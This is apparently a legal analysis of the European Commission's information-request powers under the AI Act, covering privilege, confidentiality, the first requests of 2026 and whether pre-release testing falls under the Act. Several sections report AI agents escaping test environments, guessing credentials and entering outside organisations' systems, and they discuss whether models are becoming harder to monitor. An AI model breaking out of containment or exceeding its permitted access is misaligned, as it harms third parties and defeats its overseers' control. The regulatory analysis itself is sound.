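A provider can refuse part of a valid request even if the Commission needs the information. It does not have to admit an infringement, and it can withhold certain correspondence with outside lawyers. These protections come from competition cases rather than Article 91. The cases concern the rights of the defence, which the EU courts treat as a general principle of law, so the protections should cover AI providers too. But the European Commission's text of Article 91 contains no exception for trade secrets, so the provider must hand them over and rely on the Commission to protect them.

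### Facts, documents and admissions

The Court of Justice (1989) limited forced self-incrimination in *Orkem* and *Solvay*, which it decided on the same grounds. A company must supply the facts it knows and the documents it has, even if they help to prove an infringement. But the Commission may not compel answers that might involve admitting an infringement the Commission has to prove. According to the case summary *Orkem v Commission (Judgment)*, the Commission went too far by asking for details of "every step or concerted measure" that the company had considered or taken to support price initiatives.

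In 2001 the Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, applied this rule question by question in a case brought by the steel tube producer Mannesmannröhren-Werke. The Commission suspected that producers had met to fix prices. It could ask for facts about the meetings and for existing documents, but it could not ask the company to describe the meetings' purpose, because answering truthfully might have meant admitting an infringement. This limit applied even though the company had to answer that part only if it could not find the documents. The Court also annulled a question about how four agreements from 1962 related to the producers' meetings and decisions, because the company would have had to assess possible infringements itself.

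The Court refused to recognise an absolute right to silence. It pointed out that a company that hands over a damaging document can still argue later that the document means something else.

Competition law now states the rule in a recital, which Advocate General Wahl (2015) quoted in *Buzzi Unicem SpA v European Commission*. The AI Act has no such recital, but *Orkem* was decided before the competition law recital existed, so it did not depend on it.

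The Commission could hardly fine a provider for not answering a letter under Article 91 but treat the letter as voluntary when the provider invokes its rights. That would weaken any objection that the rule protects companies only from compulsion and that the Commission called its first such letters simple requests.

A provider that relies on *Orkem* should say which question it is declining and answer the others. If it silently leaves something out, it risks a fine for an incomplete answer.

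### Advice from lawyers

The protection for legal advice goes back to the Court of Justice's *AM & S Europe Limited v Commission of the European Communities* (1982). It covers written communications that serve the client's rights of defence and come from an independent lawyer (one the client does not employ) who is entitled to practise in a member state.

This last requirement is awkward for American AI companies, because advice from a San Francisco firm does not qualify if the lawyers who wrote it cannot practise in the EU, even if an American court would protect it. Advice from a lawyer at the Brussels bar can qualify.

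Legal advice can be protected even if it is much older than the investigation. In *AM & S*, the Court protected legal opinions from 1972 and 1973 on avoiding conflict with the Community authorities, although the Commission did not order the company to produce them until 1979. Advice that outside lawyers gave on Article 55 before a model's release could therefore qualify if it relates to what the Commission later investigates.

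Gauci (2025), in *Secrecy Without Oversight*, points to a later judgment, *Orde van Vlaamse Balies*, that protects confidential legal communications under Article 7 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. A provider could cite it to argue that the protection also covers outside legal advice unrelated to its defence.

The Court of Justice confirmed in *Akzo Nobel* (2010) that in-house lawyers do not count as independent. The dispute concerned two emails between a manager and a lawyer in the group's legal department. The lawyer belonged to the Netherlands Bar, and his contract required the company to respect his professional independence. The Court still held that an employee cannot ignore the employer's commercial strategy, and is therefore less able than an outside lawyer to deal with conflicts between that strategy and professional duties.

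To withhold a letter, the provider must show that it meets the conditions, but it need not reveal the contents. It could list the author, recipient, date and purpose. If the Commission is not convinced, it can treat the answer as incomplete and pursue a fine, and the EU courts can review its decision. In *AM & S*, the company gave the disputed documents to the Court in a sealed envelope.

### A risk memo, a legal review and a loaded question

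Suppose a safety researcher writes a memo a week before a release saying that the company's cyberattack tests do not meet the standard in Article 55. The memo already exists, so the provider must hand it over if the Commission needs it. *Orkem* would only prevent the Commission from making the company make the same admission in its reply. Copying the memo to an outside law firm would not protect it. The General Court has extended legal privilege to internal papers that a company prepared exclusively to seek outside legal advice, but this memo was written for the managers deciding on the release.

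An in-house lawyer's review of the release is not privileged either, even if it discusses only the company's legal duties. If the review repeats advice from a qualifying outside lawyer, the provider can black out those passages and explain why. Under this rule, in-house lawyers, who may know the model best, may stop putting their doubts in writing if the Commission can read them.

A provider asked "why was this test insufficient?" can reject the premise and supply the facts. Any direct explanation would accept that the test fell short. If the test was the provider's main evidence that it had evaluated the model properly, this could amount to admitting a breach of Article 55.

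The Commission can get most of what it wants by asking how long the testers worked, what tools they had and which kinds of attack they did not try. It can also request any document in which the company recorded the test's weaknesses. It is less clear whether a company must answer the question "Why did you consider this test sufficient?" The Commission would be inviting the company to justify its decision, which signatories of the Code have already promised to do. But under the Mannesmann judgment a company can limit itself to factual answers and existing documents, so a cautious signatory might send its Model Report and add nothing.

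A provider that never wrote its Annex XI file would admit a breach of Article 53 by saying so. If it claimed that *Orkem* allows it to stay silent, the claim should fail, because a provider could otherwise escape the duty to supply the file by not writing one. The Commission would in any case learn much the same thing from the provider's failure to produce the file.

### What officials may do with an answer

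The AI Act's *Article 78* requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to keep the information they obtain confidential. They must protect trade secrets (including source code), public security and the conduct of investigations. According to *Recital 167*, the aim is "trustful and constructive cooperation" between authorities. Trade secrets are not protected in the cases covered by Article 5 of the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, which include revealing wrongdoing in the public interest.

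Under Article 78(2), authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary", so providers could argue for a narrower test than the one in *Meta*. Authorities must also secure the data and delete it as soon as they no longer need it. The Act sets no fixed retention period, and the Commission could argue that it needs a provider's answer for as long as it can still impose a fine.

Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union separately requires EU officials to keep professional secrecy, even after they leave their jobs. The European Commission's procedural regulation applies the same duty to the independent experts the Commission appoints to evaluate models.

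National authorities may need a provider's answers when they investigate a product built on its model. Under the competition rules in the Mannesmann case, national authorities could use information the Commission had obtained from a company only to decide whether to start their own procedure. They then had to ask the company for the facts themselves, as the Court of First Instance explained. Since 2004, however, Article 12 of Regulation 1/2003 has let national competition authorities use information from the Commission as evidence when they apply the EU competition rules. An AI provider that relied on the older limit would therefore have a weak argument, especially over its technical documentation, which Article 53 of the AI Act requires it to supply to national authorities on request.

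A provider may object to a particular national authority seeing its secrets, for instance because that country's government owns shares in a competitor. In *SEP* (European Court Reports, 1994), the Court of Justice considered whether a company can protect its business secrets from national authorities and what the Commission must assess before passing them on. The provider should raise its objection when it answers, since it may not know when the Commission plans to share the document.

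The scientific panel may see answers that it asked the Commission to obtain, and Article 78 covers its members too. The Commission can also appoint panel members to evaluate a model, so someone who has read a provider's answers could later test its model. The Commission may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it adequately.

### Other companies' lawyers and experts

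Competitors can gain indirect access to one provider's answers if the Commission uses them in a case against another. Under Article 8 of the procedural regulation, the accused provider can ask for access to the file once it has received preliminary findings. It gets the documents mentioned in those findings, with business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the whole file unredacted, provided that it has named them to the Commission in advance and they accept the Commission's terms.

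Suppose the Commission accuses company A of weak cyberattack testing and relies on company B's methods to show what good testing looks like. A's outside expert can read B's full test protocol, perhaps only at the Commission's premises, but cannot describe it to A's engineers, who might be the only people who know why B's method would not work on A's model. A's outside advisers have one week to ask for a version that A itself can see, and the Commission may grant the request only if that version is indispensable to A's defence.

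An adviser who takes a job with A or one of its competitors within three years of the investigation's end must tell the Commission and confirm that they no longer have the documents. The regulation does not forbid the move, and the adviser could still remember useful details, such as a good test design. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold or redact a document if showing it even to outside advisers would do too much harm, after weighing that harm against the accused company's right to be heard.

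### Marking business secrets

Article 9 lets the Commission require a company to identify the business secrets in its documents and name the people or companies it wants to keep them from. The Commission may set a deadline for the company to justify each claim, supply a version without the secrets, and briefly describe each deletion. For example, B might black out the prompts that defeated its safeguards and describe them as "12 prompts used in cyberattack tests", but it would struggle to justify blacking out all 400 pages of the protocol.

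If B does not do this, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. If B claims confidentiality and the Commission disagrees, the Commission must tell B that it plans to disclose the information. B then has one week to object. If B objects, the Commission must issue a reasoned decision to proceed and wait at least another week, which gives B time to ask a court to intervene. B gets no such notice for information it never claimed was confidential.

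Article 9's general ban on disclosure covers material obtained for proceedings that the Commission has opened. An answer to an earlier information request may therefore have only the more general protection of Article 78 at first. Providers should mark their secrets when they submit the answer, since the document could enter a case file years later, after the employees who understood it have left. The same applies to anything they volunteer in a structured dialogue.

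### Requests from the public

Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001 gives EU citizens and residents a right to request documents held by the EU institutions, including documents that companies sent them. A journalist could ask the Commission for a provider's answers or its Model Report. The Commission normally has 15 working days to reply and should consult the provider unless it is clear whether the document can be released.

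The Commission can refuse disclosure if it would undermine commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless an overriding public interest justifies it. The Commission must also refuse disclosure that would harm public security, even if another public interest favours it. This second exception could justify withholding the details of a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons, but it would be a weak reason for withholding the number of testers. If only some passages need protection, the Commission should generally release the rest.

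The Court of Justice lets the Commission presume that disclosing documents from cartel files would do harm, without examining each one. It is unsettled whether the same presumption covers AI files. The restrictions in Articles 8 and 9 support applying it once the Commission has opened proceedings, because the public would otherwise have easier access to the file than the accused company. Before then, the Commission has less reason to avoid examining each document.

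### What industry asked for

In April 2026, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body for technology companies, argued that the Commission's draft procedural regulation gave companies too little time to defend themselves and too little protection for sensitive information (CCIA Europe, 2026). The final text met some of these concerns.

| What CCIA Europe wanted | What the Commission adopted |
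|---|---|
| At least four weeks to respond to preliminary findings, and up to two months in complex cases | At least 21 days, instead of 14 in the draft |
| Exceptions to the 50-page limit for responses | No exceptions, although supporting annexes do not count |
| Extensions of the one-week period for objecting to disclosure | One week, with no specific provision for extending it |
| File access only for those who need to know | Access for named outside advisers, with exceptional refusals |
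| A formal right to object to an expert | A right to submit reasoned observations |
| Mandatory security checks on experts, and deletion when their contracts end | The Commission must assess their security, and Article 78(2) requires deletion when the need for the data ends |
| No interim measures before proceedings, or at least a right to be heard first | The power remains, with no express right to be heard |

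CCIA Europe's two main concerns, access to evidence and the protection of secrets, can conflict. A provider accused of an infringement needs to see the evidence against it, which may include a competitor's secrets. When the Commission accuses the competitor, the same provider wants its own secrets kept from that competitor. Letting only outside advisers read the full file seems a reasonable compromise, although one week is a short time to object to the disclosure of hundreds of technical documents.

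The complaint about logging is stronger. The draft allowed the Commission to make providers "disable and remove" logs of its access to a model (PPC Land, 2026). CCIA Europe objected that providers need logs to detect intruders and that Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity. It suggested using controlled test environments instead. The final text allows the Commission only to have logs disabled, and only as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. The Commission has good reasons to hide its test questions from the provider, but the regulation does not require it to keep its own log, so investigators might have little evidence if someone stole information during an evaluation.

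CCIA Europe also asked for a detailed cybersecurity provision modelled on the EU's data protection law. The Commission did not add one, so its systems need only meet the general standard of "adequate and effective" measures in Article 78. A provider therefore has little assurance about how officials will store information such as a list of the prompts that still defeat its safeguards.

### The case against secrecy

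People outside the Commission and the companies worry that too much will stay confidential. A provider can tell the public that its model is safe while expressing more doubt to the Commission. Independent researchers cannot compare the two accounts unless the provider or the Commission publishes the second. They also cannot tell whether the AI Office overlooked a weak test, which is a serious gap when the Office has few staff and many of the people who could spot the mistake work elsewhere.

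Enforcement of the Digital Services Act, under which the Commission has been sending information requests for longer, gives some support to this concern. *The Role of Requests for Information in Governing Digital Platforms* (2025), a case study of the Commission's investigation of X, describes that enforcement as "substantially opaque" because few legal documents on the methods, sources and results of investigations are public.

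Gauci goes further and argues that companies can use trade secrecy to obstruct regulators as well as the public. This argument is less convincing for requests under Article 91, since a provider cannot use the value of the information as a reason to refuse to answer. Gauci proposed giving companies 30 days to justify confidentiality claims. A year later, the Commission adopted a version of this idea in Article 9, but without a fixed number of days and only for deciding who else may see the information.

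Gauci's distinction between public and confidential disclosure is more useful. Companies can reasonably give the Commission details that they would not publish, and some details would help attackers. But the case for confidentiality is much stronger for source code and working attack prompts than for a model's test scores or a company's reasons for accepting a risk. Margoni and King (2026), writing about training data, stress that EU law protects information as a trade secret only if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to protect it. A failed safety test may embarrass a provider without giving competitors anything they could use, and in that case the provider's claim to secrecy is weak.

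None of this requires the Commission to publish such a result on its own initiative. The exceptions in the Trade Secrets Directive may protect an employee who reveals wrongdoing, but they do not give researchers a right to see the file. The Commission could still publish its questions and versions of the answers from which companies have removed their secrets. Article 9 already lets it demand these versions for its case files, so publishing them would take little extra work.

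## The first requests, August to December 2026

The Commission has published neither its first requests under Article 91 nor the answers. Outsiders know about them mainly from press reports, from Mätzler, and from statements by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology. The accounts agree that the first letters went out in late August 2026, and that OpenAI and Anthropic later had to answer questions about agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) that had entered other organisations' systems during testing. The accounts differ on who received the August letters.

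### Contact before the powers applied

The Commission was talking to OpenAI and Anthropic before it could compel them to answer. In May, the US radio station KFGO quoted a Commission spokesperson as saying that OpenAI was "proactively offering to give access", and that exchanges with Anthropic were good but had not reached that stage. Virkkunen said that from August, requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would "become mandatory", according to Agence Europe.

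In July, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had left its test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had gained access to three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Officials quoted in a news report on the website of the stock exchange operator Euronext said both companies had told the Commission before telling the public. One official said the Commission would see whether it needed to "follow up more formally". It could not yet follow up formally because Article 91 would not apply for another few days.

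### The letters of 24 August

The Commission sent the first letters on Monday 24 August, 22 days after the power took effect. Mätzler gives the date and the letters' title, "Simple request for information". Under other EU laws, a company may leave a letter with that title unanswered. Virkkunen confirmed the requests to Euractiv that week but did not name any recipients. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them.

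Virkkunen said the Commission had sent questions about safety and security to some providers of the most advanced models, and questions about copyright and transparency to more than 30 companies.

The Commission's first safety questions were about how companies use cybersecurity and physical protection of their infrastructure to prevent people or AI from stealing their models. Someone who copies a model's weights can run it without the safeguards that the company applies to its own service, and the company cannot update or withdraw the copy. Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity for models with systemic risk, so the Commission can easily connect these questions to a legal duty.

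The Commission also asked how much access companies give to outside evaluators and how they take account of safety recommendations from outside. Access affects what an evaluation can find. For example, an evaluator who can use only the public version of a model may see it refuse a dangerous request without learning whether it could have carried the request out. The question about recommendations covers how companies respond to advice, since a company could give excellent evaluators access and still ignore what they recommend.

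These two questions are harder to connect to the text of the Act, because Article 55 requires evaluation but does not expressly require outsiders to take part. For signatories of the Code of Practice, the connection is clear enough, because the Code requires a company that used no independent evaluator to explain why. For other providers, the Commission would have to argue that a state-of-the-art evaluation includes outside testing, or that it needs to know who ran the tests to judge them.

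The last safety topic was how companies monitor a model's use after release. This monitoring is relevant to the duty to keep track of serious incidents, because a company that does not look for misuse will find few incidents to report.

According to Virkkunen, the Commission sent its copyright questions to developers that had not published the required summary of their training content or had not answered its informal questions about copyright. Euractiv had reported earlier that many developers had published only sketchy summaries or none at all. Unlike the duties in Article 55, the duties on copyright and training summaries apply to every provider, as the Commission repeated in its press release on the start of enforcement, reproduced in 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

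### Who received the August letters

Other accounts divide the recipients differently. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) appeared in the regulatory news service MLex on the same day as Euractiv's report. Two later reports draw on interviews with Virkkunen. Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026) carries a Reuters article, and Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) relays reporting from the German news agency dpa.

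| Account | Safety and security questions | Copyright and transparency questions |
|---|---|---|
| Euractiv, 26 August | Some developers of the most advanced models | More than 30 companies |
| Borak, 26 August | More than 30 companies for both subjects together | More than 30 companies for both subjects together |
| Dunya News, 10 October | More than 30 companies | Sent later, number not given |
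| Inside IT, 12 October | More than 30 companies for both subjects together | More than 30 companies for both subjects together |
| Mätzler, 2 December | Extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk | General questions to model providers, number not given |

Euractiv's version is the most convincing. It came two days after the letters, from an interview with the commissioner responsible, and it explains why each group of companies received its questions. It also fits the law, because the Code's drafters expected about 5 to 15 companies to have duties under Article 55, and a safety questionnaire sent to more than 30 would have gone well beyond them. Borak and Inside IT need not contradict this, because both may have given the total for the two subjects.

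The Reuters account is harder to reconcile with Euractiv's because it puts the copyright questions after the safety questions, while Euractiv had already reported both on 26 August. The Commission may have sent more copyright questions in September, which would make both accounts partly right. The Reuters article also gives the maximum fine as 7% of turnover, which is the limit for practices the Act bans, instead of the 3% that applies to model providers. This error makes its other details slightly less reliable.

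Mätzler's description suggests there may have been one general letter, with an extra part for models with systemic risk. That would fit Virkkunen's two groups if some companies received both parts. Mätzler also infers from the letters that the AI Office expects providers to have checked whether their models are covered, drafted their documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. On that reading, the August letters were a test of whether companies had prepared during the year before enforcement.

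The recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak. In October, Virkkunen confirmed that they included Chinese companies, but did not name them. Inside IT reports that the Commission's demand to these companies was binding, which suggests that the Commission considered a reply mandatory, regardless of the letter's title.

### October and the two named companies

Virkkunen spoke about the requests several times in October. On the 9th, she opened a special meeting of the scientific panel, which the Commission had called to discuss models escaping their developers' control. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), she told the experts that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The first of the requests' three topics was security, including whether models run in environments they cannot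 break out of. In August, she had described security mainly as preventing theft of the model, but her October description also included preventing the model from escaping.

On the same day, she told Reuters that she was assessing the companies' responses. Some answers had therefore arrived within 46 days of the first letters, although the Commission has not disclosed the deadlines. Three days later, Inside IT reported that the Commission had demanded information from companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. Until then, the Commission had not named any recipient.

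In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen said that the requests addressed "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used", but did not name the companies. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic and to the summer's incidents. It reported that the AI Office had sent the requests because it considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient.

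That judgement does not mean either company concealed anything. A company that volunteers documents chooses what to include, and may reasonably describe how an agent got out without explaining how the company had assessed that risk beforehand. The AI Office needs that explanation to judge compliance with Article 55. Making a formal request also gave the Commission the power to fine the companies for a false or missing answer.

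It is unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic had already received a letter in August. Virkkunen's remarks to the panel suggest that they had, since any list of the providers of the most advanced models would probably include both. Her three topics in Dublin also match the safety questions she had described in August. But she had told Euractiv that the August request did not go to every provider, because the Commission had been in very close dialogue with some of them, and both companies had been in such contact since at least May. Stanciuc, relaying Bloomberg, also dates the two companies' requests to October. Euronews' explanation makes more sense, too, if the AI Office had only voluntary documents and no formal answers yet.

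The difference matters for judging how quickly the Commission acted. If the companies received their first formal questions in October, the AI Office relied for about two months on what they volunteered, although it could compel answers from 2 August. If they had already answered a letter in August, the later questions followed up on a more general inquiry, and the Commission moved faster than its critics suggest.

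The Commission had not opened formal proceedings against either company. Euronews described it as investigating them, which is correct in the ordinary sense of the word.

### The questions reported in November

In November, Uuk summarised a report by Maximilian Henning of the news outlet Rapporteur, who wrote that the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about the incidents. The Commission confirmed much of this on 25 November. According to its *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to report every instance in which their models "breached containment", whether the EU was affected, and what they had since changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices. Henning also reported questions about whether the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

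These questions probably belonged to a later letter than the one covered by the first October reports. The scientific panel contributed to them after its special meeting on Friday 9 October, and Inside IT had named the two companies by the following Monday. The Commission is unlikely to have received the experts' proposed questions and sent them within a single weekend. However, Stanciuc's account of the October requests also includes the questions about the breaches and their effects in the EU. The simplest explanation is that the Commission sent the additional questions later in October and the press reported them in November, but it may also have sent further questions in November.

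The request for every breach is more demanding than a question about the known incidents. Until then, the Commission had relied largely on what the companies chose to disclose. A full list would let it compare the public incidents with the others and see, for instance, whether Anthropic's three intrusions were unusual or part of a longer series. But the list depends on what counts as a breach. If an agent opened a website that its test was supposed to block and then did nothing else, one company might include this and another might not, and the more careful company would look worse. The Commission would need to define "breach" in its request to make the two lists comparable.

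The question about the EU helps establish whether the incidents concern the Commission, since the Act is about risks with a significant impact on the EU market. In their open letter to EU leaders that month, the civil society organisations said that AI systems had attacked European IT systems in loss-of-control incidents. The Commission was still asking the companies where the EU had been affected, so it evidently did not yet have a complete answer it was willing to rely on.

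The question about monitoring is more forward-looking, and it shows the scientific panel's influence most clearly. The European Commission lists the monitorability of models among the subjects of the special meeting, along with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. If companies find it harder to tell what their models are doing, they may also find it harder to detect the next escape. Even a complete list of known breaches would then be less reassuring, because it could omit breaches that nobody detected.

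The panel seems to have helped informally. In its announcement, the Commission says the experts contributed questions to the AI Office's requests, but it does not mention a substantiated request from the panel under Article 91(3). The Commission would therefore have to justify the questions under the ordinary test, as necessary to assess whether the companies comply.

### The position in early December

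Both companies had replied by early December, and the Commission was assessing their answers. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against them could open that month or in January. According to Stanciuc's summary of that report, people familiar with the matter thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment, although the Act exempts research and lawyers dispute whether it covers testing before release. Neither company immediately commented.

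The Commission's spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied the plan. In Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026), published on 1 September, Virkkunen said the Commission was ready to take every step necessary to make companies respect the Act. According to Bot Mutiny, she said almost the same in Dublin six weeks later, so her statements probably do not signal a particular next step.

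Both companies replied, so a fine for failing to reply at all is no longer realistic. The Commission could still find an answer incomplete or misleading, or conclude from a truthful answer that the company had not assessed its risks properly. It could also ask more questions, evaluate the models, or decide that it has no case. The December reports do not cover the copyright questions, so it is unclear how many of the more than 30 companies have since published their training summaries.

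### Priorities behind the requests

The AI Office used the power differently for copyright and safety. On copyright, it wrote to many companies about publicly visible gaps, an approach that takes little work because officials can send much the same letter to each company and check the result on its website. On safety, it asked fewer companies about matters that are almost impossible to see from outside, such as who can access the model weights and how closely a company follows its evaluators' advice. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, so the Office could hardly have examined 30 detailed safety answers at once.

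The safety questions focus more on whether a company can keep control of its model, including theft, containment and monitoring after release, than on what the model can do. Fortune (2026) reported that when enforcement began, the Commission listed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights as systemic risks, alongside loss of control and cyber offence. The public accounts of the requests mention no specific questions about the first three. Virkkunen told dpa that the risks were currently mainly in cybersecurity and that she expected more serious ones later, such as the use of AI to develop biological weapons. The scientific panel began planning its work on those subjects on 23 November, so later requests may cover them.

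The public accounts also do not mention a demand for the full technical documentation, which is slightly surprising because Article 91 makes that documentation the easiest thing to request. The letters may have included an unreported demand for it. If they did not, the AI Office decided that specific answers about security would be more useful than a general description of each model.

The choice of companies is harder to defend as a way of finding the greatest risks. OpenAI and Anthropic received detailed questions after disclosing incidents themselves, while a company that kept similar incidents quiet might have received none. Borak also mentions incidents involving Meta's models, but the reports and the Commission's announcement name only OpenAI and Anthropic as having to answer the questions about containment. Meta has not signed the Code, and the Commission had warned in its guidelines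 that companies outside the Code could expect more requests. The Commission may have good reasons for the difference, such as Meta's incidents being less serious, or Meta may have received questions that nobody has reported.

The Commission had good reason to start with OpenAI and Anthropic, because it has to begin with what it knows, and two incidents in which models entered other organisations' systems deserved immediate attention. But this is a weak reason to question only those two companies. If only companies that disclose incidents have to list all their breaches, the others learn that it is safer to stay silent. As Mätzler notes, the AI Office also has a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on the models. These could reveal undisclosed incidents, but sending the question about containment to every provider of a model with systemic risk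 would be more direct, and would take only a handful of additional letters.

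## Whether a request can reach testing before release

The Commission asked about containment because AI agents had entered other organisations' systems during tests. In October, Constantin reported that lawyers consider such testing outside the AI Act's scope because the Act exempts research. If they are right, the companies may not have breached any duty under the Act, and the Commission may have lacked grounds to request the information.

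### The objection

The objection starts with Article 2(8), under which the Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Article 3(63) supports this, because its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Under recital 97, the obligations should apply once the provider has placed the model on the market.

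The next premise is that the incidents happened during exempt testing. According to MLex (2026), the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased. Anthropic's models were also being tested. So was a Google Gemini model that accessed three companies' systems, an incident covered in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

A provider would conclude that Articles 53 and 55 did not apply to the tested models. It could then refuse to answer, arguing that information about the tests is not necessary for assessing compliance because there was no duty to comply with.

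In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) of Apollo Research, which evaluates advanced AI models, sets out the textual basis for the first premise. He reads Article 2(8) as covering the period before any deployment, inside or outside the company, but leaves open which activities in that period qualify. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation built around concepts such as "placing on the market", which raises difficult questions when an unreleased model affects real systems.

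Neither Pistillo nor Gori makes the full objection. Pistillo, writing before the incidents, distinguishes the exemption from the duties that providers of covered models have before public release. Gori says only that there is no clear consensus.

A provider could also quote the European Commission's website, which describes research, development and prototyping before release as "not subject to this regulation". This is a one-line summary, but it is awkward for an authority that wants to apply the Act to testing before release.

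### Escapes and real-world testing

Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that a test became a real-world test when the agent reached Hugging Face, whatever OpenAI had intended.

Article 3(57) defines real-world testing as temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data and check that the system conforms to the Act. An accidental escape does not fit that definition well. The Commission would have a better argument if the company had deliberately given the agent access to the open internet. Google's model, for example, found information online and guessed credentials that it treated as within the scope of its test. Whether such a test was still a simulation depends on how the company set it up, which outsiders cannot easily see.

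A model's escape also does not count as placing it on the market. Article 3(10) defines making a model available as supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, and a company whose model escapes has not supplied it to anyone.

Uuk told MLex that the Act cannot be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. A court would consider the Act's purpose, but it could not use it to override an express exemption. Other laws still apply, including those on computer intrusion and liability. Gori points out that under the EU's Product Liability Directive a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. He asks whether it should be enough for an AI company to say it did not want an incident, or whether regulators should examine what it did to prevent one. The Commission can examine this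 under the AI Act only if a duty already applied during the test.

### When the duties begin

Article 55(1)(b) may provide that duty. It requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from a model's development, placing on the market or use. The Commission can argue that a provider cannot mitigate a risk from development if its duty begins only after development ends. The provider can reply that a flaw introduced in training may cause harm after release, so the word "development" has a purpose even if no duty applies during testing.

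The European Commission takes the broader view in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, which builds its general capabilities from a large amount of data, though smaller experimental runs may come earlier. From the start of the large run, the provider must continuously assess and mitigate systemic risks, including before key decisions. The Commission repeated this position to Soares in September 2026, after the incidents had become public.

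The guidelines rely on recital 114, under which providers should take measures throughout the model's lifecycle. That recital is hard to reconcile with recital 97, and neither can override the articles. The duty to notify the Commission gives the guidelines' reading some support, because a provider must do so within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the 10^25 threshold, which may be before training ends. At least one duty therefore applies before release. But the legislators expressly set that early date for notification and not for risk assessment.

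Under a compromise reading, Article 55 would bind a provider only for models that reach the EU market, but it would then also cover how the provider had managed risks during their development. This seems the best reading, because it leaves Article 2(8) in place for research that never leads to a release and gives the word "development" a substantial meaning. Its weakness is that a provider might not know during a test whether the duty will apply, and would escape the duty if it cancelled the release after an incident.

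### What counts as the same model

The guidelines treat everything the provider later develops from a large pre-training run, before or after release, as the same model. This could matter more than the dispute over when the duties begin. If a company finishes a run in January, sells the first version in April and tests a more autonomous version in July, the July test concerns a model already on the market, so the exemption for activity before release would no longer apply.

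The provider could object that customers never had access to the July version. The Commission adopted its broad definition because techniques such as distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, make it difficult to tell where one model ends and the next begins. That is a sensible basis for a working rule, but a court might still find that a much more capable version deserves separate treatment. OpenAI's models were unreleased, but they could still have come from the same training run as a model already on sale.

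Testing a model from a separate training run may still provide information about a product on the market. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell other models, for which they must assess risks and maintain adequate cybersecurity. If a company uses the same network controls for its test environment and the servers that hold a released model's weights, an agent that defeats those controls during a test exposes a possible weakness in the protection of those weights. The Commission could then ask about the test without claiming that Article 55 applied to the tested model.

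Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggests examining whether companies follow the Code. Its signatories have committed to reassess risks after serious incidents. A company could have learned from a test that its released model also needs better safeguards.

The Commission appears to accept that duties can apply to incidents in testing. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a required report about an incident in May, when models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Stanciuc reported that Bloomberg's sources took a similar view of the summer incidents. The Commission may argue along these lines, but to prove a breach it would still need to show that a duty applied to the tested model, or that the company had neglected a duty for a model already on the market.

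### Asking whether the Act applies

A provider may have to answer a request for additional information even if it has good grounds for denying a breach. The request only has to be necessary, which is an easier test than the one for a fine, where the Commission must prove that a duty applied and that the provider breached it.

Assessing compliance includes finding out whether a duty applied. To decide whether the exemption covers a test, the Commission needs to know, for example, when the large pre-training run began, whether a model on sale came from the same run, and whether anyone was already using the tested model for ordinary work. The company holds these facts, and if it could withhold them by invoking the exemption, it would be deciding the scope of the Act for itself.

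The Commission is asking whether the provider's activity was the type of testing that Article 2(8) exempts. The provider might reply that Article 2(8) excludes such testing from the whole Act, including Article 91, but that reply assumes the testing was exempt.

A company with no model on the EU market would have a stronger argument against a request, because Article 91 allows the Commission to question the provider of "the general-purpose AI model concerned", and such a company may not be a provider at all. The Commission would first need evidence of a connection to the EU market. OpenAI and Anthropic could not use this argument for their released models. Article 91 refers to the provider's compliance, so the Commission can ask either company how a test affected its duties for those models.

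The Commission's power to ask about scope still has limits. If a test's only connection to the Act is that the exemption might not apply, the Commission should start by asking for a few dates and facts about the model's use. If the answers show that the test was exempt and irrelevant to any model on the market, the Commission could not then demand 100,000 transcripts.

A provider that relies on the exemption must also describe its activities accurately. If it tells the Commission that only its research team used a model, when 200 engineers in Dublin used it every day, it could face a fine for the false answer even if a court later finds that the test was exempt.

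### Four cases

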